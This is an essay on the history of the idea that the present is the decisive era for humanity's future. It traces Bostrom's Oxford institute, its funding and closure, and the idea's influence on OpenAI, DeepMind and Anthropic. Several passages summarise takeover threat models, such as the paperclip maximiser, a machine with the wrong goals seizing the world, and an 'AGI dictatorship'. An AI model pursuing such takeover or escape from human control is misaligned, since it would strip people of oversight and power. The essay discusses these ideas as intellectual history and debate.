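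The new evidence is far too weak to overcome odds of one in a million trillion. Other technologies, such as railways and electricity, also grew from almost nothing into a large part of the economy, so seeing it happen again does not prove that we live at the most influential time ever. In his answer to Wiblin, MacAskill did not give a new probability for that claim. But a donor who asks only whether the next 20 years are the best in the coming millennium for spending money needs far weaker evidence, which AI progress could plausibly provide.

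His comparison of the two views partly answers another of his objections, made in 2020, that people have no good record of judging how important events will be in the long run. His examples since then show that some people are good at predicting technology and disease a few years ahead, but not that anyone can tell which events will matter in a million years.

The paper comes closest to answering the argument about wiser successors with the point that some chances to act disappear before those successors can use them. The United States and China might agree now that whoever builds superintelligence first will share the benefits, because each would prefer a guaranteed 20 per cent of the power and resources to a 20 per cent chance of all of it. Once one side has won, it has little reason to sign. Treaties also take years to negotiate, and the last significant international agreement on outer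 space stayed in force almost unchanged for nearly 60 years.

Yet faster progress would also bring wiser advice sooner. If AI can provide a century of learning in a decade, putting off any permanent decision that can wait makes sense. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest a temporary agreement not to send probes to settle space beyond the solar system, so that people can first use superintelligence to think about who should own the stars. MacAskill's old argument therefore still supports leaving decisions, but no longer all the work, to later people.

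MacAskill has not resolved his earlier doubt about planning during rapid change. In 2020 he argued that fast growth can make longtermists less influential, because nobody can predict which plans will last. In the 2025 paper he accepts that decision-makers in 1925 could not have foreseen precisely what the next century would bring, and that people today face the same difficulty. If nobody can tell which actions will help, we are in the position of his hunter-gatherer, who could shape the whole future but did not know how. He therefore favours measures that would help in many different futures and cost little even if the explosion never came, such as training civil servants to use the best AI models.

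## How did the idea leave the philosophical fringe?

In the 1990s the people who discussed superintelligence were mostly hobbyists on the internet. Bostrom brought the subject to Oxford, where he ran an institute for 19 years. When MacAskill dismissed the subject of Bostrom's seminars in 2012, few academics would have disagreed with him. In 2014 Bostrom published a bestseller about superintelligence, when AI had just begun to improve quickly.

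### The mailing lists

Bostrom inherited much of the argument. Alan Turing said in 1951 that we should expect machines to take control at some point. I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing, wrote in 1965 that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, "provided that the machine is docile enough" to tell them how to control it. In *The Doomsday Invention*, a New Yorker profile of Bostrom, Khatchadourian (2015) quotes the Microsoft scientist Eric Horvitz, who remembered Good calling many of his ideas "partly baked". Horvitz noticed that people outside the field were now studying Good's idea about ultraintelligent machines like a Bible.

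In 1993, Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, predicted that people would be able to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years and that the human era would end soon afterwards. He called this change the Singularity. His prediction was already a version of the hinge of history, since it put the decisive event within the lifetimes of most of his readers.

Some of those readers were extropians, a libertarian group of transhumanists based in California. They started an email list in 1991, according to *The Politics of Transhumanism*. They hoped to abolish disease and death, perhaps by moving their minds into computers, and to settle the universe, all with the help of superintelligent machines. Khatchadourian describes the discussions as "nerdy, lunatic, imaginative, thought-provoking". *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (Bostrom, 2005) traces the wish to overcome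 human limits back to prehistoric burials.

Bostrom found the list in 1996, as a graduate student in London. He had long believed that AI would transform humanity's prospects, but he had never met anyone else who was interested. He liked the members' company but thought too many of them simply cheered for technology. A year or two later he and the philosopher David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association, which was more academic and less libertarian. In a paper from the same period, he estimated that computers would be powerful enough for human-level AI between 2004 and 2024.

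Yudkowsky was on the list too. Ough (2025), in *The Anti-Catastrophe League*, describes him as a brilliant and disagreeable young man who had taught himself after leaving school, and who often wrote to Bostrom. Yudkowsky was excited about AI at first and later became terrified of it, but he still thought superintelligence would decide everything. The fear of AI therefore developed among the same people as the hope, and both rested on the belief that one invention would settle the future.

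The inventor Ray Kurzweil brought this belief to a large public before Bostrom did. In his 2005 bestseller, *The Singularity Is Near*, he predicted that people and machines would merge. That year, Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute began working from Silicon Valley and Bostrom opened an institute at Oxford.

### An institute at Oxford

Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute owed its existence to James Martin, who had made a fortune in information technology and become a futurist. In *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, the journalist Tom Ough writes that Martin gave Oxford more than £70 million in 2005, then the largest gift in the university's nine centuries, and that a small part of it was enough to employ a few people for three years. Martin already thought of the present century as a "make or break century", according to Sandberg (2024) in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*,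 so he believed something close to the hinge claim before the institute's researchers had written anything for him.

When Anders Sandberg, a former extropian, joined Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute in January 2006, he and Bostrom were lodging in Derek Parfit's house. Bostrom had the master bedroom and collected the rent, while Parfit slept in "a little cubby hole" and came and went at odd hours. Parfit had made the basic claim about the hinge of history in 1984, and Bostrom had written about existential risk in 2002, so neither needed the other to come up with the idea.

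At first the institute had only three paid researchers besides Bostrom, and they often did other work to pay the bills. The European Union funded a project on the ethics of improving people's mental abilities. Later the reinsurance company Amlin paid for research into whether insurers who used the same models might all go wrong together. Between those two projects, in 2008, the institute held a conference on global catastrophic risks, where Yudkowsky spoke. Its staff also helped to start the blog *Overcoming Bias*, which led to LessWrong, the main forum of the "rationalist" community around Yudkowsky.

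Sandberg's figures show how much the institute's finances changed after *Superintelligence*:

| Funder | Period | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Martin's school at Oxford | 2006–2014 | £2.5 million |
| Amlin | 2013–2016 | £0.9 million |
| Private donors | Before 2016 | £0.76 million |
| Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that Elon Musk funded | 2015 | $1.8 million |
| European Research Council | Mid-2010s | €2 million |
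| Open Philanthropy | 2017 | £1.6 million |
| Open Philanthropy | 2018 | £13.3 million |

The first three rows add up to about £4.2 million for the institute's first decade. Open Philanthropy, which Karnofsky co-founded, promised three times as much in a single grant in 2018. The institute never managed to spend much of that grant, though it had about 40 staff at its peak, just before the pandemic.

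By 2015 the institute was sharing its offices with the Centre for Effective Altruism, and Toby Ord worked with both. In 2009 he had met MacAskill, then a graduate student, for coffee, and they had talked for five hours about how much people should give away and to whom. They then set up Giving What We Can, whose members give 10 per cent of their income to charities they consider effective. Most of these charities treated neglected diseases in poor countries.

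Effective altruists were looking for the best use of their money and careers, and the philosophers down the corridor argued that one cause mattered more than all the others. Sandberg says effective altruists learned about existential risk from the institute, while its researchers learned from them to choose topics by asking where their own work would make the most difference. Without this alliance, Bostrom's papers might have persuaded many readers but given them no way to act.

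The institute's people also started other organisations. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, its administrator, became the first executive director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, founded in 2012. Allan Dafoe set up a team in 2017 to study how governments and companies should manage AI. It grew into the institute's largest team, then left Oxford in 2021 to become the independent Centre for the Governance of AI. Katja Grace and others began the surveys of AI researchers that developed into AI Impacts. Sandberg gives outsiders much of the credit for building these fields and says that one of the institute's main roles was to give them a stable home.

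### *Superintelligence* finds its readers

In 2009 Bostrom began a book about existential risk in general. The chapter on AI kept growing, so he moved it into a new file, which became *Superintelligence*. The same year, Horvitz brought leading AI researchers together at Asilomar in California to discuss the long-term effects of their work. Most doubted there would be an intelligence explosion. Bart Selman, who helped run the meeting, remembered the mood as "it's all academic—it's not going to happen".

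In 2014 and 2015, Parfit and the moral philosopher Peter Singer considered the book important, and admirers compared it to *Silent Spring*, Rachel Carson's 1962 book on pesticides. Bill Gates recommended it, and Musk and Sam Altman praised it. Speaking in China about people who saw no problem, Gates asked, "How can they not see what a huge challenge this is?"

Many AI researchers were still unimpressed. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, called the fear of intelligent machines a "Frankenstein complex". Jaron Lanier, a Microsoft researcher, thought the debate was really about religion. Khatchadourian found parts of the book so speculative that they were hard to take seriously, and thought Bostrom had contributed more rigour than originality.

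The critics had a stronger case about the speculation than about the dates. Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford told Khatchadourian that AI was "eons away". Etzioni said nobody responsible would predict "anything remotely like A.I." within five to ten years, but ChatGPT came out seven years later.

Bostrom's timing was lucky. Between the Asilomar meeting and the book, researchers had made great progress with deep learning, in which large networks learn patterns from data. In October 2014 Tomaso Poggio of MIT said computers would need at least another twenty years to learn to describe what was in a picture. A month later Google announced a system that wrote captions for photographs. Kurzweil's bestseller had done little to persuade the researchers at Asilomar, and if Bostrom had published in 2009 he might have done no better. Progress in AI made people willing to listen, and his book was available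 when they wanted an explanation.

Khatchadourian's November 2015 profile openly described the transhumanist origins of Bostrom's ideas. Bostrom wore a band around his ankle with the contact details of Alcor, a company that would freeze his body when he died. "My background is transhumanism," he reminded Khatchadourian. Twenty years earlier, this background might have kept the article from being printed, but by 2015 it was a colourful detail about an Oxford philosopher.

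### The essay and the talk

Most people who learned about superintelligence in 2015 probably never read Bostrom's book, which is long and has many notes. Tim Urban's popular blog *Wait But Why* offered an easier introduction. The second of the two essays in *The Artificial Intelligence Revolution* (Urban, 2015) begins with Bostrom's remark that "quite possibly the entire future of humanity depends" on solving this problem in time.

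Urban drew the intelligence of different animals as a staircase. He wrote that a chimpanzee can't build a skyscraper or even grasp that people built it. A machine two steps above us would be as far beyond us as we are beyond chimpanzees, and we couldn't understand what it was doing even if it tried to explain. He suggested that such a machine might then climb each further step in hours. This is a vivid account of the fastest version of Bostrom's argument, but Bostrom had also allowed for a takeoff lasting decades.

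Bostrom gave his own short version of the idea in a 2015 TED talk, *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?* He asked the audience to imagine that the Earth had formed one year ago. Humans would then be ten minutes old, and the industrial era would have started two seconds ago. (Ten minutes on this scale is about 86,000 years, less than half our species' real age.) He showed a graph of world output over the past 10,000 years, which is nearly flat until it shoots upwards at the end, and joked that it was a curious shape for a normal condition. MacAskill later considered this evidence of unusual growth the best argument for the hinge.

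He ended by imagining people a million years from now looking back at this century. If things turned out well, he said, they might say that "the one thing we did that really mattered was to get this thing right". Of his popular statements, this comes closest to Parfit's. He was comparing AI with everything else people do this century, and he didn't say that later centuries would matter less. He was also talking only about a future in which humanity survives, as MacAskill thinks Parfit was. But a listener could easily leave with the simpler belief that our generation decides everything.

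An undated copy of the TED page for Bostrom's talk shows 4.6 million views. As the ideas spread, people dropped some of his qualifications. In the talk, he cited a survey asking AI experts when there would be a 50 per cent chance of human-level AI. The median answer was 2040 or 2050, depending on the group, and he added that "nobody really knows". In *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?*, a post for the Future of Life Institute, Haas (2015) reported that Bostrom expected us to reach *superintelligence* by 2040 or 2050. Haas, who was writing for an organisation that agreed with Bostrom, had turned a 50 per cent chance into a forecast and human-level AI into something far more powerful.

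### Why people listened

Bostrom's position at Oxford helped a great deal. He told Khatchadourian that cranks had traditionally occupied the subject, and that academics avoided it for fear of looking like cranks themselves. Journalists could quote him more comfortably as the director of an Oxford institute than as a member of the extropian list. In 2015 Musk pledged $10 million for research on AI safety, and academics took him seriously and applied for the money.

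Bostrom's examples were also easy to retell. In 2003 he imagined an AI whose job is to make paperclips, and which turns first the Earth and then parts of space into paperclip factories. *Superintelligence* begins with sparrows who want an owl to help them build their nests. They go looking for an owl's egg before anyone has worked out how to tame an owl, and Bostrom leaves the story unfinished. At TED he said the train of AI progress would probably not stop at "Humanville Station".

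People can repeat these stories without knowing any mathematics or computer science. The stories illustrate the argument well, but they aren't evidence for it. The paperclip story assumes that the machine has a single fixed goal and enough power to take over the world, and critics dispute both assumptions. Such cases are what people remember, even though Bostrom told the TED audience that they were "cartoon examples".

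In the last chapter of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom also suggests that some thinkers should put off the eternal questions for a while, because their successors will be better able to answer them, and help humanity survive until then. He repeats a colleague's joke that a Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, shows that the winner could have done something important and didn't. He made a similar point to Khatchadourian, saying that if a giant bulldozer is coming tomorrow, there's little sense in spending today digging a tunnel with a shovel, but you might put up a sign to make sure the bulldozer digs in the right place.

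Parfit had told his readers that they lived at a decisive time but not what to do about it. Bostrom gave them a technical problem, how to control a machine more intelligent than its makers, and a reason to start working on it before anyone had built one. At a Royal Society meeting in 2015, he complained that people thought the problem was either hopeless or so easy that it would solve itself. He said both views gave them an excuse not to try.

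This demand was both clear and flattering. The institute named its meeting rooms after Vasili Arkhipov and Stanislav Petrov, two Soviet officers who may each have prevented a nuclear war. Khatchadourian sensed a belief there that a few technical people working in obscurity might save the world. Some of them may be right, but this is an attractive belief to hold about oneself, and MacAskill's warning about confirmation bias applies to recruits as much as to philosophers.

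### How far did it spread?

Bostrom used to complain that scholars did about ten times as much research on dung beetles as on existential risk. In 2022 the careers organisation 80,000 Hours estimated that about 400 people worldwide were working directly on preventing an AI catastrophe. The field was still tiny, but almost none of those jobs had existed when Bostrom's institute opened.

Politicians had also started to pay attention. Bostrom briefed a United Nations committee in October 2015. Sandberg names eight of the institute's researchers who were invited to speak to the British parliament. In 2021 Boris Johnson, then prime minister, quoted Ord's *The Precipice* to the UN General Assembly. In *Letter from Utopia*, Bostrom said that he had achieved his first aim, getting people to take the problem seriously, and that the challenge now was to direct their concern towards something constructive.

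Bostrom and his colleagues clearly helped to spread concern about AI, but it is much harder to say how many people also came to believe in the hinge of history, the idea that our time is the most influential there will ever be. Somebody can work on AI safety because they fear for their children, with no opinion about the next million years. None of the evidence above measures belief in the hinge of history, and there seems to be no survey on the question.

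### Why did Oxford close the institute?

The university closed the Future of Humanity Institute on 16 April 2024. In a farewell statement on its website, the institute complained of "increasing administrative headwinds" in the Faculty of Philosophy, which housed it. The faculty had frozen the institute's hiring and fundraising in 2020, and in late 2023 it decided not to renew the remaining contracts.

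Staff had been frustrated for years. They invented a unit of work, "the Oxford", equal to reading and writing 308 emails, the number it had taken to get one small grant into the institute's account after the funder and the university had both approved it. During the pandemic a researcher, Jan Kulveit, wanted to extend a Covid-19 forecasting project to the whole world. He was offered money, but accepting it through the university proved too difficult, and the extension never happened.

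Oxford has said much less. It told Ough that it regularly reviews how best to organise its research and recognised the institute's "important contribution". Bostrom says the university told him it didn't have the capacity to manage the institute. The head of the faculty declined to comment, so most of what we know about the dispute comes from people who worked for Bostrom.

Even so, some of them blame their own side. Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that the institute "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Some complaints against it were petty: staff used Gmail instead of Outlook, travelled without risk assessments and once forgot to cancel a visitor's SIM card, leaving the faculty to pay the bills. But the institute was also a poor fit for the faculty. It had outgrown the faculty and employed far more non-philosophers than philosophers. Niel Bowerman, a former assistant director,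 said the faculty valued papers in prestigious journals while the institute valued "cool ideas that could improve the world".

Bostrom made little effort to smooth this over. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran the institute's programme for young researchers, resigned in 2021 in a letter saying that Bostrom put his own research ahead of relations with the university. The letter reached the faculty, and Bostrom thought this set the institute back by about a year. The institute also asked Open Philanthropy to press the vice-chancellor for more independence, which was poorly received. Sandberg admits that he and his colleagues "did not invest enough in university politics". The Global Priorities Institute, which studied related questions in a more conventional academic style, outlasted Bostrom's institute in the same faculty. This suggests that the faculty objected more to how his institute operated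 than to what it studied.

Émile Torres, a former longtermist turned fierce critic, found an email that Bostrom had sent to the extropian mailing list in 1996, when he was 23. He claimed in it that Black people were less intelligent than white people, said he liked that sentence, and used a racial slur to describe how others would hear it. On 9 January 2023, knowing the email was about to come out, Bostrom published it himself with an apology. "I completely repudiate this disgusting email," he wrote. He also said that unequal education and healthcare could lead to differences in ability, and that whether genes played any part was outside his expertise. Some colleagues found the apology insensitive. Torres and other critics took the email and the apology as evidence that eugenics lay behind longtermism.

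Oxford suspended Bostrom and investigated, then told him in August 2023 that it did not consider him a racist and believed his apology was sincere. The email can't have caused the freeze, which had started more than two years before, and Bostrom says the university told him that the email played no part in the closure. But the suspension probably hurt the institute, because it kept him from speaking to his colleagues for months while the institute was struggling to survive.

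The email is a good reason to examine closely what Bostrom means by improving humanity, since he counts some failures to transform human biology as existential catastrophes. But it isn't evidence for or against the claim that the next few decades will decide the future.

At a wake for the institute in an Oxford pub, Ord said its closure had been "overdetermined". It had been shrinking for years, and by June 2022 it had no more staff than in 2017. Many who left had gone to think tanks, governments and the leading AI companies. Bostrom told Ough that the closure was a relief and that he wished he had closed the institute himself in 2019 or 2020.

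## How did it reach the people who build AI?

Elon Musk and Sam Altman both publicly recommended *Superintelligence* before they helped to found OpenAI in December 2015. The founders of DeepMind and Anthropic don't seem to have credited Bostrom as an influence, but they moved in the same small circles. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta now describes the present as decisive in similar language, though there is no sign that he got the idea from Bostrom. People inside the companies came to treat Bostrom's argument for caution about AI as a reason to help build it.

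### DeepMind

The oldest link is through Shane Legg, one of DeepMind's three founders, and owes little to Bostrom's book. Legg completed his doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence*, in 2008, six years before the book came out. In a 2011 interview on LessWrong, he called AI his "number 1 risk for this century", just ahead of an engineered disease. By then he was trying to build it with Demis Hassabis, a former chess prodigy and games designer whom he had met at University College London. In 2010 the two had gone to the Singularity Summit, a conference run by Yudkowsky's institute, where they looked for an investor.

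Legg knew the people who worried about superintelligence, and he shared their worry before most of the world had heard of it. That makes DeepMind part of the same circle, but it doesn't show that Bostrom persuaded Legg.

According to Khatchadourian, DeepMind's founders set two conditions when Google bought the company: Google could not use their work for espionage or defence, and an ethics board would oversee the research as it got closer to true AI. The second condition suggests they expected the last stage to be the dangerous one. Anders Sandberg, at Bostrom's institute, was glad that DeepMind was among the most likely to succeed, because its founders recognised there were problems.

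In 2015, Hassabis described the company to the Royal Society as an "Apollo Program" whose two steps were to solve intelligence and then to "use it to solve everything else", including climate change, disease and poverty. If one invention will solve all the other problems, it makes sense to work on that invention first. Bostrom had used similar reasoning when he suggested that philosophers leave the eternal questions to their cleverer successors, though he wanted people to work on controlling the kind of machine Hassabis was building.

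### Musk and Altman recommend the book

Bostrom's influence on Musk is easy to document. On 3 August 2014, Musk posted that Bostrom's book was "worth reading" and that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes" (Pasick, 2014, *Elon Musk Says Robots Could Be More Dangerous Than Nukes*). In another post that day, he hoped that humans were not "just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence". A boot loader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over control.

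Musk also paid for the research. In January 2015, Galef's *Elon Musk donates $10M to our research program* announced Musk's gift to the Future of Life Institute. That July, within a year of Musk recommending Bostrom's book, Oxford University's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research on safe and beneficial artificial intelligence* (2015) reported that Bostrom's institute and its Cambridge counterpart would share a £1 million grant, with money from Musk and Open Philanthropy.

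Altman was running Y Combinator, a company that invests in startups, when he wrote the blog post *Machine intelligence, part 1* in early 2015. In it he called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" and described Bostrom's *Superintelligence* as "the best thing I've seen on this topic". Bostrom makes much of the same argument, including the point that a machine could wipe people out in pursuit of almost any goal.

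Altman was as cautious as Bostrom about timing. He found it hard to have a strong opinion about whether such a machine was ten years away or a hundred. He believed its arrival would be decisive, but he did not claim that the decisive time had come. In *Machine intelligence, part 2*, he asked governments to regulate the technology and hoped regulation would slow down "the bad guys" and speed up "the good guys".

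Altman was clearly thinking about Bostrom's argument a few months before he proposed the project that became OpenAI. But his recommendation doesn't prove that Bostrom's book changed his mind. He had worked in Stanford's AI lab as a student, and he might have become afraid of AI without Bostrom.

### The founding emails

Musk later sued OpenAI, and the lawsuit made many of the founders' emails public. *OpenAI email archives*, a collection on LessWrong, contains dozens of them. None mentions Bostrom, though some are partly blacked out. A commenter there writes that Musk and Altman both read *Superintelligence* and that each met Bostrom at least once in 2015, but gives no source.

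On 25 May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that he had been wondering whether humanity could be stopped from developing AI, and that he thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI". Musk replied that this was "probably worth a conversation".

Altman had turned a warning about superintelligence into a plan for building it. If the first superintelligence will shape everything that follows, it matters a great deal who builds it. If nobody can prevent it, a worried person may do more good by building it than by warning about it. Altman also had to assume that AI was unstoppable and that his group would be safer than Google, but he didn't argue for either assumption in the email.

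Bostrom had made the first assumption himself. In a paper from the 1990s that Khatchadourian quotes, he predicted that people would create superior artificial intellects if they could guarantee these would never harm anyone, and probably even if they couldn't. He did not conclude that his readers should help create them.

In June 2015 Altman proposed that a foundation should own the technology and use it "for the good of the world". When it was unclear what that meant, five people would decide: Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Altman himself. Musk replied, "Agree on all". If Bostrom was right about superintelligence, this plan would have let five men from the technology industry decide humanity's future.

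By the time OpenAI launched that December, its founders were promising to spread AI as widely as possible. *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), a post on the blog Slate Star Codex, quotes Musk telling a journalist that there were two schools of thought, one favouring many AIs and the other a small number, and that "we think probably many is good". Greg Brockman, another founder, explained in an email a few months later that many AIs with about the same abilities could keep any one bad actor in check. The founders were trying to prevent what Bostrom called a singleton.

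Someone sent Musk the Slate Star Codex post in January 2016, and he forwarded it to his colleagues. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's leading scientist, summarised the post's concern as a "hard takeoff", a very sudden jump to superintelligence. In his summary, if safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would help an unscrupulous person with enough hardware build unsafe AI. Sutskever didn't dispute this, and replied that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He wrote that the "Open" in its name meant that everyone should share the benefits, and Musk answered "Yup".

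Three weeks after the launch, the founders had privately accepted that they would one day keep secrets, because they took a fast takeoff seriously. In a 2017 paper on openness in AI, Bostrom also warned that sharing research could intensify a race between developers.

### Who might become a dictator?

The main danger in Bostrom's book is a machine with the wrong goals, but in the emails it is more often a rival. Musk wrote in February 2016 that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress". He accused it of having a "one mind to rule the world philosophy" and said it would be "really bad news" if DeepMind won.

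The founders also began to expect the decisive moment much sooner. In July 2017 Sutskever argued that in four years computers might be fast enough to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI) overnight. AGI means AI that can do most of what people can. He thought finding the right algorithm would take another two to four years. With enough money, he wrote, OpenAI had "a real chance at setting the initial conditions under which AGI is born". He also predicted that robotics would be "completely solved" within three years, which was far too optimistic.

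That September, while the founders were negotiating over who would control a new for-profit company, Sutskever and Brockman sent Musk and Altman a long email. They wrote that if the project succeeded, this would turn out to have been "the highest stakes conversation the world has seen". They said OpenAI existed partly to avoid an "AGI dictatorship". They shared Musk's fear that Hassabis might create one, but said the structure Musk wanted would let Musk himself become a dictator if he chose to. They also asked Altman why he cared so much about being chief executive and whether AGI was really his main motive.

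Musk replied within ten minutes that he had "had enough". He left the board in February 2018. That December he told the others that without a dramatic change, OpenAI had no chance, "Not 1%", of mattering compared with Google. He also said that "humanity's future is in the hands of" someone whose name is blacked out in the LessWrong collection. Tech Emails, an index of documents from the trial, gives the name as Demis.

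This is an extreme version of the hinge idea, in which one man decides the future at one moment. Even if the first developer does decide everything, it was a poor forecast of who that developer would be. OpenAI released ChatGPT less than four years later, and Google was soon trying to catch up.

### The charter and the trial

In its Charter, published in April 2018, OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development might become a race with no time for safety. It promised to stop competing and start helping if another project that shared its values and cared about safety came close to AGI first. One possible trigger was a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years. But OpenAI also wrote that it had to be at the cutting edge, because arguing for safety and good policy would not be enough. The charter doesn't mention Bostrom, who had warned about such races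 in his book, so by itself it shows only that OpenAI's thinking was similar to his.

In a draft announcement in March 2019, Altman repeated the promise for a new company whose first investors could earn up to 100 times their money. He said OpenAI would be willing to merge with an organisation that shared its values, even if the investors then got nothing.

When Musk's lawsuit came to trial in Oakland in April 2026, he gave a simpler account of OpenAI's origins. "The reason OpenAI exists is because Larry Page called me a 'specieist,'" he testified, according to *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (Roytburg, 2026). Here the word means someone who favours humans over future digital life. Musk also described his other companies as protection for humanity. He said Neuralink, which makes brain implants, aimed for safety through "AI-human symbiosis", and he called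 SpaceX "life insurance for life as we know it".

Musk dated his quarrel with Page, the co-founder of Google, to 2015, but his biographer Walter Isaacson put it in 2013, as a commenter on the LessWrong collection points out. If Isaacson is right, the quarrel happened before Musk recommended Bostrom's book and about two years before OpenAI began, so it is less likely to have been the only reason for OpenAI's founding. According to a New York Times account quoted in the same thread, Page expected many kinds of intelligence to compete for resources one day and thought the best would win. He seems to have agreed with Musk that superintelligence would transform the future, but he didn't mind if humans lost control of it.

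The idea of a decisive lead also came up at the trial. *Worries about AI's risks to humanity loom over the trial pitting Musk* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports that Stuart Russell, a leading computer scientist testifying for Musk, said the first company to develop AGI would have "a very big advantage" and a growing lead. Brockman told the jury that OpenAI's work was "about humanity as a whole". The judge kept the dangers of AI out of the case as far as she could, and remarked that Musk was running a company "in the exact same space" despite the risks he described. Neither Roytburg nor Ortutay and O'Brien report any testimony about Bostrom.

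OpenAI had tried to stop Russell from testifying. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI calls Stuart Russell a "doomer" in court*, OpenAI's lawyers called him a "prominent AI doomer" and his views "alarmist", although Altman had once signed a public warning that AI might cause human extinction. In 2015 Altman had given much the same warning as a reason to fear machine intelligence.

The jury sided with OpenAI in under two hours, and Musk said he would appeal. KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reports that OpenAI's lawyers had argued Musk knew about the plans for a for-profit company and sued too late. A verdict on those grounds would be little evidence of why either man founded OpenAI.

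### Anthropic

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. They included Dario Amodei, who became chief executive, and his sister Daniela, who became president. Both had close ties to effective altruism. When Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, it disclosed that Dario was one of its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Holden Karnofsky, who was engaged to Daniela. Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board at about that time and went to work for Anthropic in 2025. Daniela has since said she doesn't identify with the term "effective altruism".

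The founders therefore belonged to the circle in which Bostrom's ideas were common knowledge. But *Core views on AI safety* (2023), their fullest early explanation of why Anthropic exists, mentions neither Bostrom nor effective altruism. They believed that AI might have as much impact as the industrial and scientific revolutions, perhaps within a decade, and wrote that it was hard to overstate "what a pivotal moment this could be". They also hoped to "differentially accelerate" safety work, a phrase that may have come from Bostrom at second hand, since it resembles his advice to develop protective technologies faster than dangerous ones.

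They also applied MacAskill's objection about false alarms to themselves. They wrote that almost everyone who has thought their own work might be one of the biggest developments in history "has been wrong, often laughably ...". They answered that AI had improved predictably as companies spent more on computing power, and that this alone supported a greater than 10 per cent chance of broadly human-level AI within ten years. That chance is enough to justify preparing for such AI, though not to show that we live at the hinge of history.

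In his 2015 email, Altman wanted to beat Google. Anthropic's founders instead argued that researchers need the most advanced models to make them safe, because some dangers might appear only in systems close to human level and some safety methods work only on large models. They added that if future models are dangerous, people will probably need large models to prove it. A company could accept this argument and be content to stay level with its rivals or slightly behind them.

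They admitted this could backfire by speeding up the technology they feared. They trained the first version of their model Claude in spring 2022 and chose to use it for safety research before releasing it to the public. Critics say this restraint didn't last. An EA Forum discussion, *What could be more topical on the EAF than the theory of change and ethics of Anthropic PBC?*, includes the charge that Anthropic's leaders let people believe they would not push AI forward, then released models that did, such as Claude 3 Opus, without clearly admitting that the policy had changed.

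The founders would have preferred a slower transition, "taking place over centuries rather than years or decades", but they thought they had to prepare for the faster one they expected.

### How far is this from Bostrom?

Bostrom has always wanted people to build superintelligence eventually, so the companies did not simply misread him. He told the Royal Society that it would be "tragic if machine intelligence were never developed to its full capacity", and called it "the portal" humanity has to pass through to reach its long-term potential. Someone who hears that may well want to help build superintelligence.

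Bostrom feared that learning to control a superintelligence would take longer than building one, so he wanted people to start on control early. OpenAI and Anthropic instead work on both at once and sell the resulting systems to pay for the research. Whether that is wise depends partly on whether anyone could have persuaded other developers to wait.

### What do they say is being decided now?

Since 2025, the heads of four leading AI companies have each described the present as an exceptional time. Altman did so in the essay "The Gentle Singularity" (June 2025), Zuckerberg in a public letter on "personal superintelligence" (July 2025), and Amodei in the essay "The Adolescence of Technology" (January 2026). Hassabis has done so in several interviews, including one with the Guardian in August 2025.

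| Leader | What is at stake | Who decides | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman | Whether superintelligence is safe, cheap and widely shared | Researchers solve alignment, and society sets broad limits | The takeoff "has started", and the 2030s will be unlike any earlier time |
| Zuckerberg | Whether superintelligence empowers individuals or replaces much of society | Mainly the companies, through what they build it to do | By 2030 |
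| Hassabis | Whether AI brings abundance, and who gets it | Scientists build it, and politics distributes the gains | AGI in about five to ten years |
| Amodei | Whether humanity gets through the arrival of powerful AI without catastrophe or tyranny | AI companies, governments and the public | Powerful AI might be one or two years away |

Amodei comes closest to the original idea. His essay opens with a scene from the film of Carl Sagan's novel *Contact*, in which an astronomer says she would ask an alien civilisation how it survived its "technological adolescence" without destroying itself. Sagan called this stage the time of perils. Amodei calls the coming years a rite of passage that will test humanity as a species. He also lists AI companies, including his own, among those that might misuse the power AI gives them.

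Altman's essay is much calmer than his 2015 blog post, in which he warned that things "could get out of control very quickly". Although he now thinks superintelligence is close, he describes progress as a smooth curve and says people will go on loving their families and swimming in lakes. He still wants researchers to solve the alignment problem before superintelligence becomes widely available.

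Zuckerberg calls the rest of the 2020s "the decisive period" for the path AI will take. He contrasts Meta with others in the industry who, he says, want to use superintelligence to automate all valuable work and leave people living on handouts. For him the decision is largely a choice between companies' products. Hassabis told the Guardian that the change brought by AI could be ten times bigger than the Industrial Revolution and perhaps ten times faster. But he also said he would have preferred to keep AI in the laboratory for longer while scientists used it on problems such as cancer.

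All four say that a technology is about to change everything and that choices made soon will affect how it turns out. None says that people alive today are the most influential who will ever live. Even if the four are right, later generations could still have just as much influence, unless the choices are permanent. Amodei's fear of a lasting tyranny comes closest to value lock-in.

### Leaders who disagree

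Some leading figures in the industry reject this view entirely. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist until the end of 2025, has called the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence "complete B.S." In 2024 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that progress toward human-level AI would be gradual, and that nobody would suddenly discover a secret and switch on a machine. If he is right, there may be no single first superintelligence, and much less reason to race to build it.

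Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, was also sceptical in a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel. He dismissed companies' claims to have reached AGI as "nonsensical benchmark hacking" and said he would look instead for the world economy to grow at 10 per cent a year. Microsoft had put billions of dollars into OpenAI, so a person can invest heavily in this technology without thinking that one invention will decide the future.

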